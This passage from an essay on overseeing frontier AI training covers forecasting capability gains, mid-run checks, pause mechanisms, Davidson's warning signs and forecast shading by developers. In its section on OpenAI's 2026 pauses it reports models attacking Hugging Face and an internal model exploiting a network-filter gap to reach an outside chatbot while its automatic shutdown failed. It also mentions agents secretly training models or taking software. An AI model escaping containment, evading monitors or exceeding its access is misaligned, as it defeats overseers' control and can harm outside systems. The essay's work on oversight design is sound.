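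Across 66 tasks, NeuNeu's forecasts were off by 2.0 points on average. Standard S-shaped curves were off by 3.6 points, even when given the true future loss, which is unknown during a real run. NeuNeu's advantage was greatest on unfamiliar model families, with different data, sizes and architectures, where the errors of the S-shaped curves roughly quadrupled and NeuNeu still beat every other method. Accuracy on unfamiliar recipes matters for forecasting the effects of AI-suggested changes, because each change makes the recipe less like those in the records.

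NeuNeu also gives a range for each forecast, which a regulator can use to judge the chance that a model will cross a limit. The ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%, so they were only slightly too narrow. But accuracy varied a lot by task, with an average error of 0.5 points on one test of commonsense reasoning and 5.3 on a set of yes-or-no questions. The largest model in the tests had 12 billion parameters, far fewer than today's frontier models, and the forecasts covered only pretraining.

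Anthropic formerly tested its models after every 4-fold rise in effective compute, an early schedule for such checks. If a 9-fold rise adds 15 index points, as in the earlier example of ordinary progress, a 4-fold rise adds about 9.5, so a developer would test roughly twice before reaching a gain of 20. Within a single run, however, the tests can be far apart. If the finished model will have 16 times the effective compute of its predecessor, the 4-fold test comes about a quarter of the way through and the next one only at the end. Checks at equal intervals of training time would better cover the last and most capable part of the run.

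### Why checkpoints understate the finished model

Tests of an unfinished checkpoint usually underestimate the model. Developers often lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss further, and a model without post-training is bad at following instructions and using tools. A developer can partly correct for this by copying the checkpoint, training the copy briefly while quickly lowering its learning rate, and then giving it a short round of post-training. Testing the copy gives a rough idea of what the model could do if training ended that day.

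Gains from the full post-training are harder to allow for. Suppose the forecast's standard error of 5 points has two independent sources, 3 points from pretraining and 4 from post-training, which combine as

$$\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$$

Even if the checks removed all doubt about pretraining, the standard error would fall only to 4. If pretraining goes exactly as predicted, the chance that a run with a forecast of 14 exceeds the threshold falls from 12% to 7%, which is still too high for the 95% rule. If the pretrained model is 3 points stronger than expected, the chance rises to 23%. The checks must therefore continue through post-training, with a new test after each substantial round of reinforcement learning.

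This weakness is at the centre of a disagreement between the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures and argued for making loss a shared measure for safety standards. He proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would be convenient during a training run because the developer always knows the loss and can stop before reaching the limit.

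Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not reflect reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, another reasoning model, but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the higher-scoring o3.

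*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that, in OpenAI's own data, pretraining strength barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time. It adds that losses are hard to compare between companies because each splits text into tokens differently.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. He wants companies to track loss along with what fully trained models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. His examples are a strong case against limiting loss alone, which Pachocki didn't propose, but a weaker one against using loss to check a forecast, because a developer then only needs to compare its model's loss with its own prediction on the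 same text.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

A mid-run limit is useful only if somebody can stop the run. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller runs provided evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. The company said these decisions came at great cost and delayed its research.

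OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. On September 20, an internal research model had found a gap in a network filter and used it to ask an outside chatbot about a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI decided to abandon that model's training and start a new run.

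In November OpenAI described a central system for halting such work. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system itself goes down. The system covers all research jobs in which models generate output, including the practice attempts that reinforcement learning depends on.

Stopping within seconds matters little for a gain threshold, because a model hardly improves in two and a half hours, about 0.1% of a 90-day run. It matters far more when a model is attacking other computers. For a gain threshold, deciding whether to stop is harder than stopping quickly. When OpenAI's monitoring issues a highest-priority security alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Nobody can establish in that time whether a half-trained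 model will finish 19 or 21 points above its predecessor, so a developer and regulator would have to agree before the run which updated forecast would stop it.

Both pauses followed security incidents, and OpenAI might be less willing to stop over a disputed forecast. But halting training over a false alarm is less disruptive than it may seem, because the developer can restart from the last saved copy and use the chips for other work in the meantime.

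### A staged procedure

For one large run, the checks could fit together as follows:

1. **Forecast and permit.** The developer freezes the recipe, pilots it at several sizes and files a dated forecast with a range for the loss, the index score and the gain from post-training. The regulator applies the safety margin. It permits the run, permits it with closer checks, or asks for a smaller run or better pilots.
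2. **Check during training.** At set points in pretraining and post-training, the developer compares the loss with the predicted curve, tests a checkpoint after brief post-training and updates the forecast. It pauses if the chance of exceeding the threshold passes the agreed limit. A substantial change to the recipe requires a new forecast.
3. **Test before internal use.** Evaluators measure the finished model before staff use it for research. If the gain exceeds the threshold, the model stays out of research until the required safeguards are in place.
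4. **Publish the comparison.** The developer publishes the original forecast, every update and the result, with an explanation of any large error. The regulator uses this record to set the margin for the next run.

Parts of this exist already. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) goes further, describing a hypothetical national project in which a board would have legal authority to block the training of a new model. None of these sets a limit on capability gains, but a company that already holds such reviews could add a limit without many new procedures.

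In the example of 100 invented runs, suppose the regulator lets the 25 flagged runs start under close checks instead of refusing them. The checks stop 6 of the 7 that would exceed the threshold and wrongly stop 3 of the other 18. Lighter checks on the 75 unflagged runs stop 1 of the 3 that would exceed it and wrongly stop 2 of the other 72. This approach still misses three jumps, as before, but it wrongly blocks 5 runs instead of 18. The final test may catch the three missed jumps before those models contribute to research.

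The drawback is that 7 runs the regulator would have refused at the start now produce models, most of them unfinished, and thieves could steal them. Where theft is the main fear, the regulator should keep the strict forecast rule and accept the extra false halts.

### Davidson's warning signs and the "bare minimum" proposals

The staged procedure applies to one run at a time, so a developer could comply with it and still increase capabilities very fast. Under a limit of 20 points per run, three runs a year that each gain 15 points would all pass. A second limit, on the overall pace, would prevent this.

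Davidson (2025) designed such a limit in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*. He regards AI as very dangerous once it can triple a company's pace of software progress, meaning progress from better methods rather than more chips. For example, if the compute needed for a given ability used to halve every 12 months, it would then halve every 4 months. He wants companies to pause when they see either of two earlier warning signs, unless they have strong protections in place.

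The first warning sign is software progress in 18 months that would have taken three years at the 2020 to 2023 pace, with AI as a plausible cause. Companies would measure this every two months. The long window reduces false alarms from a lucky discovery but delays the warning. If the pace suddenly tripled, progress would reach the threshold after nine months, because nine months at triple speed and nine at normal speed add up to 36 months' worth. Davidson would therefore also accept one year's progress in six months if AI was very probably the cause. A sudden tripling would meet that threshold after three months.

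His second warning sign covers sudden jumps. The company tests whether a new model can do many AI research tasks by itself, for example 5 out of 10. It only has to be implausible that a model could fail the test and still triple the pace of research, so the test doesn't have to measure the size of the speedup. Designing such a test is much easier than forecasting a gain to within a few points, and it would work well as part of the final test before internal use.

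Davidson's warning signs rely on past progress and existing models, so they can't stop a training run before it starts. But he also wants companies to predict how fast they will progress, including how fast they would if they trained a model with 10 times more compute. Regulators could then set safety standards for access to that much compute.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which reports the conclusions of a workshop of 20 experts, relies even less on measuring gains. A company reaches the first of the paper's two thresholds when losing its AI agents would harm its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models, and should be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training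 runs. Any permission system needs this second safeguard, because an agent could otherwise train a model in secret without submitting a forecast.

The second threshold is the point at which AI agents could reach catastrophic abilities quickly, say within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run. Before that point, companies should have security that can stop both thieves and the AI systems from taking the software. They should also promptly tell their governments about catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models used internally.

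Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and the first threshold would be hard to enforce because estimates of researcher uplift vary widely. If uplift works like extra staff, this threshold corresponds roughly to an uplift above 2. Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 for Anthropic in the spring of 2026 would put the company below the threshold, while the figure of 12 that its staff informally reported in November would put it far above.

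The paper makes a strong case for acting early, since most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A forecast from pilot runs comes weeks or months before training, which is enough time to refuse a run but not to prepare those practices. Companies have to start preparing them from much rougher long-range forecasts.

### Developers who shade their forecasts

A developer that wants permission to train has a reason to forecast a small gain. In the earlier example, an honest forecast of 14 points with a standard error of 5 fails the 95% rule. If the developer reports 11, it passes, and the chance of exceeding the threshold appears to be under 4% when it is really 12%. The developer could also pass by reporting the honest 14 with a standard error of 3, which permits forecasts up to 15.1. Understating the standard error is harder to notice than understating the forecast, and it may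 not be deliberate.

Publishing forecasts and results would slowly expose persistent shading. If the true standard error is 5 points, it takes about 11 finished models to distinguish with reasonable confidence between a developer that shades its forecasts by 3 points and an honest one, which is nearly four years at three large models a year. A regulator could learn faster by also collecting forecasts for medium-sized runs, though a developer might be honest about those and shade only its forecasts for large models.

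In theory, fines could give developers a reason to forecast honestly. NeuNeu was trained with a scoring rule called pinball loss, under which a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting its true range. Suppose the regulator used this rule to fine errors in the developer's stated 95th percentile, the figure it expects the gain to stay below 95% of the time. The fine would be 0.95 units for each point by which the gain exceeds the figure and 0.05 units for each point by which it falls short. With a standard error of 5 points, an honest developer would pay 0.52 units on average, and one that lowered the figure by 3 points would pay 0.64.

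The difference is small compared with what a frontier run is worth. If permission to train is worth $500 million to the developer, the regulator would have to charge nearly $4 billion per unit to make shading unprofitable. An honest but unlucky developer might then owe several billion dollars for underestimating a gain by a point or two. Scoring rules are more useful for deciding how much to trust a developer's next forecast.

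Removing the reward for understating forecasts is probably more effective. If a developer can't use a model that exceeds the threshold internally until the safeguards are ready, understating the forecast may lead it to spend a billion dollars on a model it can't yet use. The regulator doesn't have to prove bad faith, because the same restriction applies after an honest mistake. This approach depends on a final test that the developer can't control.

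If the regulator has the raw pilot results, it can also make its own forecast by fitting several curves and reporting the full range of predictions. During the run, it could do the same with data from checkpoints. This needs little computing power, since NeuNeu produces a forecast within seconds on a laptop. Getting trustworthy data is harder. Kaplan warns that a developer can make a model's loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model, so a regulator that relied on loss alone could still be misled.

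Developers also make internal forecasts to decide how many chips to buy and what to tell investors, and those forecasts have to be realistic or even optimistic. A regulator could require developers to submit the same document that management used to approve the run, and penalize them for keeping a second set of figures. Staff would know if the figures differed, which is a good reason to give them the protected reporting channels that *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends.
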